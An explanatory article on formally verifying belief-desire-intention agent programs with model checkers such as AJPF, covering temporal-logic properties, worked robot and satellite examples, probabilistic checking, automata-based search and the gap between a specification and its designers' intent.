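# Model checking of autonomous agent programs and the assumption that the specification is right

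## Agent programs, specifications and what verification compares

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Planetary rovers, unmanned aircraft, driverless cars and inspection robots for nuclear sites all have some degree of autonomy. In some of these systems, one identifiable component, the agent program, makes the important choices. It uses information about its surroundings to choose actions that further its goals. Engineers can check such a program with a model checker, an algorithm that searches every possible run of the program for one that violates the specification. A run is a sequence of the program's states, and the specification is the written statement of what the program must do. If a complete search finds no violation, it proves that the program meets the specification.

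Engineers of older software mostly asked what a system does and when it does it. For autonomous systems, Dennis and Fisher's textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* adds the question of why the system chose to do it. They imagine a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. If it only shortens its steps on the ice, it is adaptive, because the ground directly causes the change. It starts to count as autonomous when it can also turn aside to examine an object of interest, because the ground no longer explains its behaviour and an explanation has to mention a goal.

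### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention model, or BDI, is the most common way to write a program with goals in it. It began with the philosopher Michael Bratman of Stanford, who held that an intention is a commitment that shapes later thinking, and so is more than a strong desire. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, applied this idea to artificial agents, which need time to deliberate while the world may change in ways that undermine their assumptions. Commitments keep deliberation short. A person who has decided to attend a meeting can work out how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it, and plan the rest of her day around it. An agent must still be able to change its mind, so the architecture includes a mechanism that reopens an intention when certain problems or opportunities arise. The mechanism's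 sensitivity is hard to set, because an agent that reconsiders at every surprise gains nothing from its commitments, while one that hardly ever reconsiders will miss changes that matter.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, applied the idea to engineering, using air traffic management as their example. A system that sequences arriving aircraft receives wind readings from some aircraft, at some places and times. It never senses the whole wind field at once, so it needs beliefs, a component that holds the current picture and changes with each reading. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway. Its intentions hold the course of action it has chosen. Without them, the system would have to either recompute the landing order at every step, which it may not have time to do, or carry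 out the first order to the end whatever happens. All three are ordinary parts of a computer program, despite their psychological names; Rao and Georgeff remark that a variable or a database could serve as the beliefs. Their own system, OASIS, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once in trials on live radar data at Sydney airport. Rao and Georgeff gave beliefs, desires and intentions separate data structures, which the theory did not strictly require, partly because they expected this to simplify verification.

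Programming languages for BDI agents followed. AgentSpeak, which Rao published in 1996, reduced an early BDI system to its essentials, and Jason is a practical extension of it. An intention in Jason is a plan that the agent is executing, with its variables filled in. GOAL uses declarative goals, which describe a state to bring about but not how to reach it, and by default a GOAL agent keeps a goal until it has achieved it. Gwendolen is the most important language for verification. In their paper *Gwendolen*, Dennis and Farwer wrote that they designed it to test a toolkit for model checking agent programs and did not intend it for actual programming. But Fisher, Dennis and Webster later used it to write the agents that they verified in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013).

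Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, point out that in most BDI implementations programmers write the plans in advance. The agent only selects among these plans, so they are the natural place to look for mistakes.

### Plans and the reasoning cycle

A plan is a rule with a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, usually a new goal or a change in beliefs. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and the plan can start only if the condition holds. The body lists the steps, which may be actions, further goals or changes to beliefs. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, trace this structure through the whole family of BDI languages. Fisher and colleagues illustrate it with a plan for eating,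 which looks like this in a notation close to Gwendolen's:

`+!eat : B money, B ¬food <- +!at_shop, buy_food, +!at_home, eat, +eaten`

The trigger, before the colon, is the adoption of the goal to eat. The guard requires the agent to believe that it has money and that it has no food. The body, after the arrow, tells the agent to reach the shop, buy food, get home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. Dennis and Farwer's language distinguishes an agent that believes there is no food from one that lacks the belief that there is food. An agent that has never looked in the cupboard has neither belief, so the guard would keep it from starting the plan.

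An interpreter executes these plans in a loop called the reasoning cycle. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols waypoints in a nuclear waste store and meets an obstacle on its way from waypoint A to B. In this example, one pass through the loop goes roughly as follows.

1. Perceive. Software attached to the sensors interprets their raw data and passes the agent a percept, a discrete piece of information such as "obstacle ahead".
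2. Update beliefs. The interpreter compares the percepts with the stored beliefs, adds what is new, deletes what the sensors no longer report, and records an event for each change.
3. Select a plan. The interpreter takes one event, collects the plans whose triggers match it, drops those whose guards are false, and picks one of the rest. In the rover's case this is a plan for going to waypoint C instead.
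4. Act. The interpreter takes the next step of one intention. An action goes to the software that drives the wheels; a subgoal becomes a new event and needs a plan of its own.

Languages differ in the details. Gwendolen's cycle has six stages, and a new percept creates an intention to change the agent's beliefs instead of changing them directly, so a plan can be used to check first how reliable the information is. If no plan applies to a subgoal, the interpreter raises another event to signal the problem, and the programmer has to supply a plan for that event too.

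In the third step, the guards of several plans may be true at the same moment, and the agent must adopt one. A Gwendolen programmer can supply a selection function to choose the plan. Otherwise, the interpreter takes the first applicable plan in the list, so the order of the plans sets their priority.

### An obstacle and a path

The smallest useful example that depends on that decision comes from Dennis (2022), *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a conference paper that shares its title with the 2013 article. Her agent has two plans, which depend only on its beliefs. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops. If it believes there is a path, it follows the path. A property is one statement in the specification, and the property to check here is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. Each of the two percepts can be present or absent, which gives four cases.

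| Percepts | Plans that apply | Command if the stopping plan has priority | Command if the path plan has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | None |
| Obstacle only | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Path only | Follow path | Follow path | Follow path |
| Obstacle and path | Both | Stop | Follow path |

The first and third cases cannot violate the property, because the agent does not believe there is an obstacle. In the second case only one plan applies, and it is the right one. In the fourth case both plans apply, and the result depends on which has priority, which neither plan specifies. If the path plan has priority, the agent sees the obstacle and drives on. Each plan looks correct when a programmer reads it alone, and a tester who tried the percepts one at a time would find nothing wrong. Dennis reports that the errors her method detects are typically like this one, where nobody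 has correctly decided what should happen when several events coincide.

A check like this takes three inputs. They are the agent program (here the two plans and their order), the environment model, which describes which percepts can reach the agent and when (here in every combination), and the property. The program passes if it satisfies the property on every run that the environment model allows. Otherwise the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. For the faulty agent, the counterexample is the run in which both percepts arrive and the agent sends the command to follow the path. A programmer can read it step by step and see where the decision went wrong. The result depends on all three inputs. For example, the faulty program would have passed if the environment model had left out the fourth combination.

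### Why the agent stands apart from the controller

Four cases suffice only because other software has already reduced a stream of sensor data to two yes-or-no facts. This division is deliberate in the layered architecture that Fisher and colleagues describe, where a decision-making agent sits above a conventional control system. In their example of an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a destination unaided once the agent has chosen it. The agent then has work to do only if a fault or other unexpected situation arises, or if the destination has to change.

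One benefit is that the search becomes feasible. The speeds, angles and distances that a control system handles vary continuously, so they have a huge and possibly infinite number of combinations. The agent rarely uses exact sensor values. For example, the lower layer might monitor the fuel level and report to the agent only whether it has fallen below a threshold. The agent therefore deals with a discrete set of situations, which a model checker can work through one by one.

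The other benefit is that a BDI agent's reasons for acting can be checked. Neural networks and complex control systems can also act autonomously, but Fisher and colleagues object that the reasons for their actions are often opaque. A BDI agent keeps its plans in memory, along with the goals and beliefs that led to them, so a property can refer to these directly and the model checker can look them up at every state of a run. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore leave machine learning to narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in camera images, and give the executive decisions to a BDI agent. They also value the way the model checker for Gwendolen examines the same code the agent will run in operation, so there is no separate model of the program that could come to differ from it.

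The separation narrows what a proof covers. Fisher, in slides for a 2015 workshop, said that verifying the agent establishes "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", and not what the system does. If a camera misses a wall, Dennis's agent never acquires the belief that an obstacle is there, and it can drive into the wall without violating the property. Fisher and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will bring about. They add that people judge one another in a similar way, by whether someone made a competent choice on the information available. They most want to rule out an agent that chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This is a reasonable place to begin, but passengers also need the vehicle to avoid the wall. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of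 Autonomous Systems*, a roadmap from a working group of the engineering association IEEE, give the example of a rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Following it involves perceiving the pedestrian, deciding to stop and executing the stop. They write that verification may be feasible at any one of these levels, but that connecting the levels is difficult.

The method also needs an agent with explicit beliefs and goals. Agiollo and Omicini observe that many recent agents, built around large language models and other learned components, have neither, a trend they consider dangerous.

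### Verification, validation and intent

Everything so far has concerned verification, which Dennis and Fisher define as any process that checks whether an artefact matches its specification or requirements. They contrast it with validation, which aims to ensure that the artefact meets people's real needs. This contrast depends on the difference between the specification, which is a text, and the intent, which is what the people responsible want the agent to do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

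Dennis's example can show how an agent may satisfy its specification without doing what people want. Suppose a programmer repairs the faulty agent by adding a guard, so that it follows a path only when it believes that there is no obstacle. The sensors in the example report obstacles but never their absence, so the agent never acquires the belief that the guard requires and never follows a path again. It still satisfies the property in all four cases, so verification succeeds even though nobody would want the robot. Checking a second property, that the agent follows the path when it believes there is a path and does not believe there is an obstacle, would expose the mistake. But somebody has to think of writing that property, and nothing in the program or the first property indicates that it is missing.

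Programs often leave their purpose unstated. Bordini and colleagues discuss a robot with a plan that sends it back to its charging station whenever its battery runs low. The purpose is presumably to keep the charge above some threshold, but that goal exists only in the designer's mind. A purpose is harder to write down when it involves a social standard. Leahy and colleagues say that verification needs precise, consistent and complete requirements, and that the "reasonable" conduct people expect of a human decision-maker is very difficult to turn into requirements.

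A model checker can prove that an agent program satisfies its specification, but the specification may not express what its writers wanted. How useful is such a proof if the specification may be wrong, and how can anyone find out whether it is?

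## Properties of beliefs, goals and actions in temporal logic

Nobody can judge whether a specification is right without knowing exactly what its formulas mean, and one misplaced symbol can change that meaning. Engineers usually write the properties of BDI agents in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for describing runs, extended with operators for the agent's beliefs, goals and actions.

### Statements about a run

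A run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A basic statement such as "it is raining" can be true in some states and false in others. The ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) apply within a single state, while the temporal operators relate a state to the ones that follow it.

| Formula | Name | Holds in state sᵢ when |
|---|---|---|
| `○φ` | next | φ holds in the following state, sᵢ₊₁ |
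| `φ U ψ` | until | ψ holds in sᵢ or some later state, and φ holds in every state from sᵢ until then |
| `◇φ` | eventually | φ holds in sᵢ or some later state |
| `□φ` | always | φ holds in sᵢ and every later state |

The last two are abbreviations. `◇φ` is short for `true U φ`, and `□φ` is short for `¬◇¬φ`, because a statement is always true exactly when it is never false.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds in the run's first state. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the notation with `◇raining → ○get_umbrella`. Read literally, this is an odd policy, because rain in the fiftieth state would require getting an umbrella in the second. Removing the `◇` gives `raining → ○get_umbrella`, which checks for rain only in the first state, so any run that begins dry satisfies it. To apply the rule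 in every state, the formula needs an outer `□`, as in `□(raining → ○get_umbrella)`.

The order of the operators matters too. `□◇at_base` means that at every point in the run, the robot is at its base or will be there later. `◇□at_base` means that the robot eventually gets to its base and never leaves again.

A program satisfies a formula when all its runs do, so a program might satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. For example, if a search robot finds somebody on some runs and nobody on others, its program satisfies neither `◇found` nor `¬◇found`.

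### The property language of AJPF

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is the model checker for Gwendolen and several other BDI languages. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) defined AJPF's property language, which adds five operators to LTL. Each tests a simple statement f, such as `at(2,1)`, against the data of the running system.

| Operator | True when |
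|---|---|
| `B f` (belief) | f follows from the agent's stored beliefs and its rules for drawing conclusions from them |
| `G f` (goal) | f is one of the agent's goals |
| `I f` (intention) | f is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan to achieve it |
| `A f` (action) | f was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it |
| `P(f)` (percept) | f is a percept that currently holds in the environment |

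In AJPF, the first four operators also name an agent, which the formulas in this section omit because each concerns only one agent. `P` names no agent and tests the simulated environment, so `P(f)` can be true while the agent does not believe `f`, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. After an agent takes action `f`, `A f` stays true until another action changes the environment.

Formulas can combine these tests with ¬, ∨, until and release. In its standard form, the release formula `φ R ψ` means that ψ holds up to and including the first state in which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. "Always" and "eventually" can be defined from these operators, but AJPF has no "next". Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013), in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, explain that "next" complicates the checking algorithm and that it is unclear what counts as the next step of a BDI program,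 which could be the interpreter applying one rule or a whole reasoning cycle. AJPF generally tests properties only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so a belief that comes and goes within one cycle does not affect the result.

The language also has no variables, so a statement about every square of a three-by-three grid is shorthand for nine separate statements. Its operators are what Dennis and colleagues call "shallow", meaning that a formula can refer to what one robot believes about a wall, but not to what it believes about another robot's beliefs. The language remains in use, and Dennis (2024) still describes AJPF in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* as a tool for proving LTL properties of BDI agents.

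### A robot that searches for survivors

The main example in *Practical Verification* is a robot that searches for a person buried in a collapsed building. The building is a grid of squares, and the robot's sensors detect the person only when both are in the same square. The robot's one goal is to believe it can leave. This is an achievement goal, so the robot keeps trying the applicable plans until it acquires the belief. It should reach this goal only by finding the person or by concluding that the area is empty.

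Two rules let the robot draw conclusions from its stored beliefs. It believes the area is empty if it believes every square is empty. It believes a square is unchecked if it is not in that square and believes neither that the square is empty nor that a human is there. The goal of leaving triggers all the main plans, which differ in their guards and bodies.

| Guard | Body |
|---|---|
| The robot has no belief about its position, and some square is unchecked | Record that it is in that square, and move there |
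| It believes it is in a square, does not believe a human is there, and another square is unchecked | Mark its present square as empty, record that it is in the other square, and move there |
| The same, but no other square is unchecked | Mark its present square as empty, and delete its belief about its position |
| It believes it is in a square with a human | Record that it has found the human |
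| It believes that the area is empty | Record that it can leave |

Another plan starts when the robot acquires the belief that it has found the human. The robot then sends the position to a second robot, which can lift rubble.

The first property to check is that the robot never gives up early. In words, whenever it believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. In symbols, with `leave` as the program's name for the belief that it can leave:

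`□(B leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))`

A counterexample would be a run with a state where the robot believes it can leave but believes neither of the other two things. Dennis and colleagues proved with AJPF that no such run exists, using an environment model in which the robot may or may not see a human each time it consults its sensors. The property does not require the robot to search. A robot that never moved would satisfy it, because it would never believe that it could leave.

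### Proving beliefs and proving facts

This robot can satisfy its property and still fail, like the agent whose camera misses a wall. If its sensors miss a person deep in the rubble, it marks every square as empty and leaves.

The robot can be wrong about its own position too. Its plan records that it is in the next square before the motors receive the command to go there. If a wheel then jams, the robot believes it is in a square it has not reached, and it may mark that square as empty. Checking properties that mention only beliefs cannot reveal the mistake, because the beliefs are the same whether or not the wheels turn.

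Dennis and colleagues write this limit into their formulas. They replace the traditional safety property `□¬bad`, meaning that nothing bad ever happens in the world, with `□B ¬bad`, which concerns the agent's beliefs, and `◇good` with `◇B good`. One reason is that a model of the world contains many assumptions, buried so deep in its code that users and even the modellers may not notice them. A proof about beliefs avoids most of these. Anyone who wants a conclusion about the world can then add the missing assumptions explicitly, for example that the sensors detect a human exactly when one is there.

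This is a reasonable trade-off, but it makes the exact form of the belief property important. The formula `□B ¬bad` requires the agent to believe, in every state, that nothing bad is happening. *Practical Verification* explains it as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens, which is a weaker condition and the natural reading of `□¬B bad`. Dennis and colleagues use this second formula in their work on exporting models and explain it in almost the same words. The two formulas differ because an agent may have no belief about the matter, like the agent that has never looked in the cupboard.

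For example, suppose a delivery cart alternates forever between two states, waiting and driving. It hits something every time it drives, but its program has no belief about collisions. Let `bad` mean that a collision is happening.

| | State 0 | State 1 | True in every state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The cart waits | The cart drives into something | |
| The cart's beliefs | `waiting` | `driving` | |
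| `¬bad` | True | False | No |
| `B ¬bad` | False | False | No |
| `¬B bad` | True | True | Yes |

The cart satisfies `□¬B bad` only because it cannot represent a collision. A programmer could make any other agent satisfy it by removing every plan and percept through which the agent might notice harm. The belief `bad` is also false in all three states of the small program that Dennis and colleagues use to show their export format. That program would pass the check, but passing would not show whether it avoids harm.

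`□B ¬bad` is harder to satisfy, since the agent must believe `¬bad` in every state, including the first, when it may not have sensed anything yet. The published grammar also lets `B` apply only to a simple statement, so `¬bad` needs a name, such as `safe`, and the programmer has to write code that keeps this belief up to date. But the stronger formula can also be satisfied trivially, because a cart that starts with the belief `safe` and never deletes it satisfies `□B safe` even if it collides repeatedly.

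Both formulas are more informative alongside one that connects belief to evidence. If the environment model includes a percept for collisions, the property `□(P(collision) → ◇B collision)` requires the agent to form the belief at some point after each such percept, and the cart would violate this property on the first impact.

### Kinds of property

A safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. A finite beginning of a run is enough to refute a safety property, because nothing later can undo the bad event, but it cannot refute a liveness property, because the good event might still happen. In a finite-state program, a counterexample to a liveness property is typically a run that enters a loop and repeats it forever without the good event happening.

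Dennis and colleagues prove properties of both kinds for the rescue robots and for a group of satellites. In the satellite example, a leader program gives each of four satellites a position in a formation, and each satellite tells the leader when it is holding its position. Some properties also concern whether messages are honest or how agents form intentions. The table gives one example of each kind. Where the printed formulas misplace or omit a □ or a bracket, the table follows the English sentences printed with them.

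| Kind | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The leader never believes that it has given the left-hand position both to satellite 1 and to another satellite | `□(B position(ag1,left) → ¬(B position(ag2,left) ∨ B position(ag3,left) ∨ B position(ag4,left)))` |
| Liveness | If the searching robot never believes that it sees a human, it eventually believes of each square that it is there | `(□¬B human) → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))` |
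| Honest messages | A satellite reports that it is holding its position only if it believes that its position is the middle one and that it is holding it | `□(A send(leader, maintaining(ag1)) → (B my_position_is(middle) ∧ B maintaining(middle)))` |
| Intention | Whenever the lifting robot believes there is a human at (X,Y), it eventually intends to free the human or believes that the human is free | `□(B human(X,Y) → ◇(I free(human) ∨ B free(human)))` |

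Unlike the earlier property about leaving, the liveness property rules out a robot that never moves. It still concerns where the robot believes it has been.

The honesty property compares what a satellite tells the leader with what the satellite believes, so an honest message can be false if the satellite is mistaken about where it is. Honesty is a safety property, and a satellite that never sent a message would satisfy it. Dennis and colleagues therefore also check that, if the satellite's planning and movements succeed, it eventually believes that it has told the leader it is holding its position. The honesty formula is also stricter than its English version. Because `A send` stays true until the next action, the satellite must keep both beliefs until then, not just have them when it sends the message.

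Intentions are useful when even a property about eventual beliefs cannot be proved. The lifting robot keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear, but nothing in its program guarantees that they ever will, so proving `◇B free(human)` requires an assumption about the sensors. The robot's decision to try, however, depends only on its program. The operator `I` tests that decision better than `G`, because a robot with the goal of freeing the human but no applicable plan would satisfy a formula about goals but not one about intentions.

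Even so, the formula is satisfied by a robot that forms the intention and abandons it a moment later. Release can express a lasting commitment:

`□(I free(human) → (B free(human) R (I free(human) ∨ B free(human))))`

Under this property, once the robot intends to free the human, it keeps the intention until it believes the human is free, or forever if it never believes this. This is close to Bratman's idea of an intention as a commitment. The property may also be too strong, because it forbids the robot to give up on one person to reach another it has a better chance of saving. Whether the robot should be allowed to do so is a question about intent that the logic cannot settle.

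### Probabilities

An LTL property either holds on every run or fails. If a drone's radar sometimes misses another aircraft, the property that the drone always evades a potential collision fails, whether the radar misses one aircraft in ten or one in a million. Dennis and colleagues deal with this by exporting the program's behaviour to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

AJPF already explored every outcome of a random choice, but it did not record how likely each one was. An added Java component labels each branch with its probability. AJPF can then build a graph of states with a probability on every transition and export it in PRISM's input language. The example is a drone with a radar that works 90% of the time. The drone's agent program contains no probabilities; the simulated environment supplies them by withholding one radar warning in ten. PRISM calculated a probability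 of 90% for the property `□(P(collision) → ◇A evade)`.

That figure depends on how AJPF defines an action. In the exported model, a drone that evades the first potential collision meets a second one while the evasion is still its last recorded action. `A evade` is therefore already true when the second potential collision arises, and the formula holds at that point whether or not the radar detects it. The result is correct for the formula, but checking for a new evasion each time would require a different property.

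A more elaborate model added take-off, an air traffic controller and a navigation system that could tell the drone to land or change its heading. It also lowered the chance of a potential collision from 100% to 90%. The probability that the drone would evade a collision when one was possible fell to 30%, because it often followed instructions to land or turn instead. This does not show whether those runs were dangerous, because the property counts only evasion as correct and landing may also be safe.

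### What agents could bring about

LTL also describes only the runs of the program as it stands. It cannot express whether a team of agents could guarantee some result by choosing their actions well, or whether they could do so with additional plans. Strategy logics address these questions. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which `⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ` means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. A strategy is a function that gives an agent's next action for every history of states.

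ATL allows any strategy that is physically possible, including ones that no plan in the agent's program would ever produce. Yadav and Sardina therefore propose a variant called BDI-ATLES in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012). Its formula `⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ` has the same meaning as ATL's `⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ`, except that some agents must behave as BDI agents, with the plans listed in ω and the goals in ϱ. Each action of such an agent must come from one of its plans, when the plan's condition is true and the agent still has the goal that the plan serves.

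One example is a game with three locations in a row, A, B and C. A piece of gold lies at C, and the depot is at B. The player starts at B and its opponent at A, and the player wins by bringing the gold to the depot. The player has a winning strategy if it has plans for moving, picking up gold and dropping it. If it lacks plans for picking up gold, the opponent may win, even though the board and the player's physical abilities are the same.

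Yadav and Sardina can separate these two reasons for failure in a single formula:

`⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{∅,∅} φ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ`

The left side places no restriction on the agents' plans, so it means that the group could physically achieve φ. The right side means that the group can still achieve φ with the plans and goals it actually has. If the whole formula is false, the task is feasible but the program is at fault, because a plan is missing, a plan's condition is too narrow, or the agents have the wrong goals. This check could catch an error like the added guard that stopped the robot from ever following a path, but only if someone had specified following the path as a task.

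BDI-ATLES is further from practical use than the export to PRISM. Yadav and Sardina restrict it to plans whose body is a single action, which excludes most of the rescue robot's plans as written. Dennis and colleagues listed an export from AJPF to an ATL model checker as future work.

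## How a model checker examines every run of an agent program

The standard way to check every run of a program is the automata method, which represents the runs as a finite graph in which a violation appears as a loop. A model checker cannot try the runs one at a time, because there may be infinitely many and each may go on forever.

### From a formula to a search for a loop

The robot with one plan for stopping and another for following a path can serve as the example again, in the faulty version where the path plan has priority. This time the property is that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it eventually stops:

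`□(B obstacle → ◇A stop)`

The model checker first negates the property. The negation, `◇(B obstacle ∧ □¬A stop)`, holds on a run if at some point the robot believes there is an obstacle and, from then on, its most recent action is never `stop`. A run satisfies this formula exactly when it violates the property.

The second step turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run one program state at a time. The machine has a few states of its own, some of which count as accepting. It accepts a run if it has some way of reading it that visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for this formula has two states, q0 and q1:

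- It starts in q0, and it can stay there whatever it reads.
- It can move from q0 to q1 when it reads a program state in which the robot believes there is an obstacle and its last action was not to stop.
- It can stay in q1 as long as the robot's last action is not to stop. No transition leads out of q1, so if the robot does stop, this attempt to read the run fails.

Only q1 is accepting, so the automaton accepts a run only if it can enter q1 and stay there forever. This means that the robot believed there was an obstacle and never stopped afterwards. When the obstacle appears, it is not yet known whether the robot will stop later, so the automaton can either stay in q0 or move to q1, and the search tries both.

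The third step combines the automaton with the program. To keep the example small, suppose the robot perceives nothing at first, an obstacle may later appear alone or with a path, and the percepts then stay the same. The faulty program has three states, counting only those at the end of a reasoning cycle.

| Program state | Beliefs | Last action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | None | None | s0, s1, s2 |
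| s1 | Obstacle | Stop | s1 |
| s2 | Obstacle and path | Follow path | s2 |

The combined graph is called the product. Each of its states pairs a program state with the automaton's state after reading it. The product starts at (s0, q0) and can stay there or move to (s1, q0), (s2, q0) or (s2, q1). The pair (s1, q1) cannot arise, because the automaton cannot enter or remain in q1 when the robot's last action was to stop.

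Finally, the model checker searches the product for a loop that contains an accepting state and that the program can reach from its start. The pair (s2, q1) leads back to itself, so it forms such a loop. The counterexample is the run that goes from s0 to s2 and stays there, in which the robot sees the obstacle and the path together and follows the path forever. If the stopping plan has priority instead, the last action in s2 is to stop, and the product contains no pair with q1. The search then finds no such loop, which proves the property.

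A common algorithm uses two nested searches. The outer search visits every pair that the program can reach, and for each accepting pair the inner search looks for a path back to it. A run that ends needs separate treatment, because it contains no loop. According to *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, when the program reaches an end state, AJPF checks whether the automaton is in an accepting state.

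The search takes time proportional to the size of the product, which is at most the size of the program's state graph multiplied by the size of the automaton. An automaton for a formula of length n may need on the order of 2ⁿ states. The search time is therefore linear in the number of program states, for a given number of transitions per state, and exponential in the length of the formula.

Few formulas are long enough for the exponential growth to matter. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster gave AJPF increasingly long formulas about the satellite leader. AJPF ran out of stack memory while building the automaton for the longest, which had five assumptions before its conclusion. Even short formulas affect the size of the search. When Dennis and colleagues checked six properties of one program, in which three agents bid for a task, the searches covered between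 79 and 294 states.

### Running the agent in a machine that can go back

In the example, a table supplied the program's states. A real agent program has no such table, so a program model checker has to produce the states by running the code.

AJPF does this with several layers of software. The lowest is Java Pathfinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. JPF executes compiled Java code, as any Java virtual machine does, but it can also return to an earlier point in the run. Whenever execution could continue in more than one way, for example because either of two agents could run next, JPF stores a backtracking point and follows one option. When the program ends or reaches a state that JPF has already reached, JPF returns to the last point with an untried option. By itself, JPF checks for deadlocks, failed assertions and unhandled errors. The open-source version had no support for LTL,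 so Dennis and colleagues added the automata method.

The next layer is the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a toolkit of Java classes for writing interpreters of BDI languages. It supplies belief bases, plan libraries, intentions and common rules for changing them. Dennis and colleagues needed about two weeks to write and debug an interpreter for GOAL with it, and about a week for a smaller language called SAAPL. The agent program runs in one of these interpreters, and a controller alternates between one reasoning cycle and one step of the property automaton. To check whether `B obstacle` is true, the controller calls the same procedure that the interpreter uses to evaluate plan guards, so belief means the same thing in a property as in a plan.

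Random choices work in a similar way. Normally, a Java component picks one option at random. Under AJPF, JPF intercepts the call to that component, creates a backtracking point and explores every option in turn. If the simulation of the drone's radar instead generated a random decimal number and compared it with 0.9, JPF would have to explore 2⁶⁴ branches, although only two outcomes matter to the agent.

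JPF could run an agent interpreter without these additions, but it would stop to check for alternatives at many points inside a reasoning cycle where they make no difference to the agent. AJPF marks these stretches of code as atomic, so JPF runs each one without stopping. Bordini and colleagues measured the effect on an agent whose goal was to pick up an object. Plain JPF visited 11,080 states in seven minutes, and AJPF visited 11 in four seconds. AJPF also lets programmers exclude counters and similar bookkeeping from the comparison of states. Otherwise, a counter that increases on every cycle would make every state count as new, even when the program had returned to an earlier one.

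Model checking happens before the agent goes into operation, so, as Luckcuck and colleagues note, it does not slow the agent down. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), a recent application, AJPF checks a BDI agent that performs a safety function for a robot.

### What the proof takes on trust

A proof from AJPF depends on the interpreter, the toolkit and the checker, as well as on the environment model.

AJPF executes the interpreter's code, so a mistake in the interpreter affects the runs that AJPF searches and may show up as a counterexample. This helps only if the deployed agent uses the same interpreter. If a GOAL program passes the check in AJPF's interpreter and then runs in the standard one, its users have to trust that the two behave alike. Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of GOAL's published rules and did not prove the two sets of rules equivalent, though they expected the proof to be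 manageable. In their two-stage work, they compare the choice of interpreter to a choice between C compilers and recommend AJPF's interpreters where the software needs certification. But they also say that the standard interpreters are often faster, easier to use and more up to date, which gives developers a reason to deploy the one that AJPF did not check.

A mistake in the toolkit can be harder to notice because guards and properties use the same procedure to determine what the agent believes. If that procedure wrongly reported a belief, the agent would act on it and the model checker would use it to evaluate the property, so the check could succeed despite the mistake.

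The checker includes JPF's virtual machine, which has to execute Java code in the same way as an ordinary one. It also relies on programmers to exclude data from the comparison of states only when that data doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. If they exclude data that does, JPF will treat a new state as one already visited and skip the runs that follow from it. Dennis and colleagues tested the remaining part, AJPF's own LTL algorithm, against well-known pitfalls, but they acknowledge having much less assurance that it is correct than they have for SPIN, a general-purpose model checker that began at Bell Laboratories in the 1980s.

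These gaps are real, but they seem less serious than the gap between a specification and what people want. Many programs share the same interpreter and checker, so each new use is another chance to find a mistake, whereas a specification usually belongs to one program.

### Why the time grows faster than the states

The journal article *Practical Verification* gives timings for the rescue robot's first property, that it never gives up its search early.

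| Grid | Squares | States | Time | Average time per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 52 | 31 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 6 by 6 | 36 | 187 | 14 minutes 6 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

The larger grid has four times as many squares and about 3.6 times as many states, but the check took 27 times as long. Most of the increase therefore came from the extra time the checker spent on each state.

AJPF has to execute a lot of Java code in JPF's slow virtual machine to get from one state to the next, and a larger grid means more code to execute. The rule that the area is empty requires a belief about every square, and the search for an unchecked square may also go through many of them. If the interpreter searches a list of n beliefs for each of n squares, the work grows with n², which would be a factor of 16 here. The measured time per state grew by a factor of seven to eight, so such lookups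 could explain it. JPF also has to store and compare larger states. Two timings are too few to separate these causes.

The number of states stayed small because the example has one robot and little that can vary. It usually grows rapidly as a system gains parts, a problem known as state explosion. Two agents with 100 states each have up to 10,000 joint states, and three have up to a million. Dennis and colleagues found exponential growth when they added agents to an auction and to a system for assigning tasks. Similarly, twenty independent yes-or-no percepts give about a million combinations in each reasoning cycle, so whether a search is feasible depends largely on which percepts the environment model includes.

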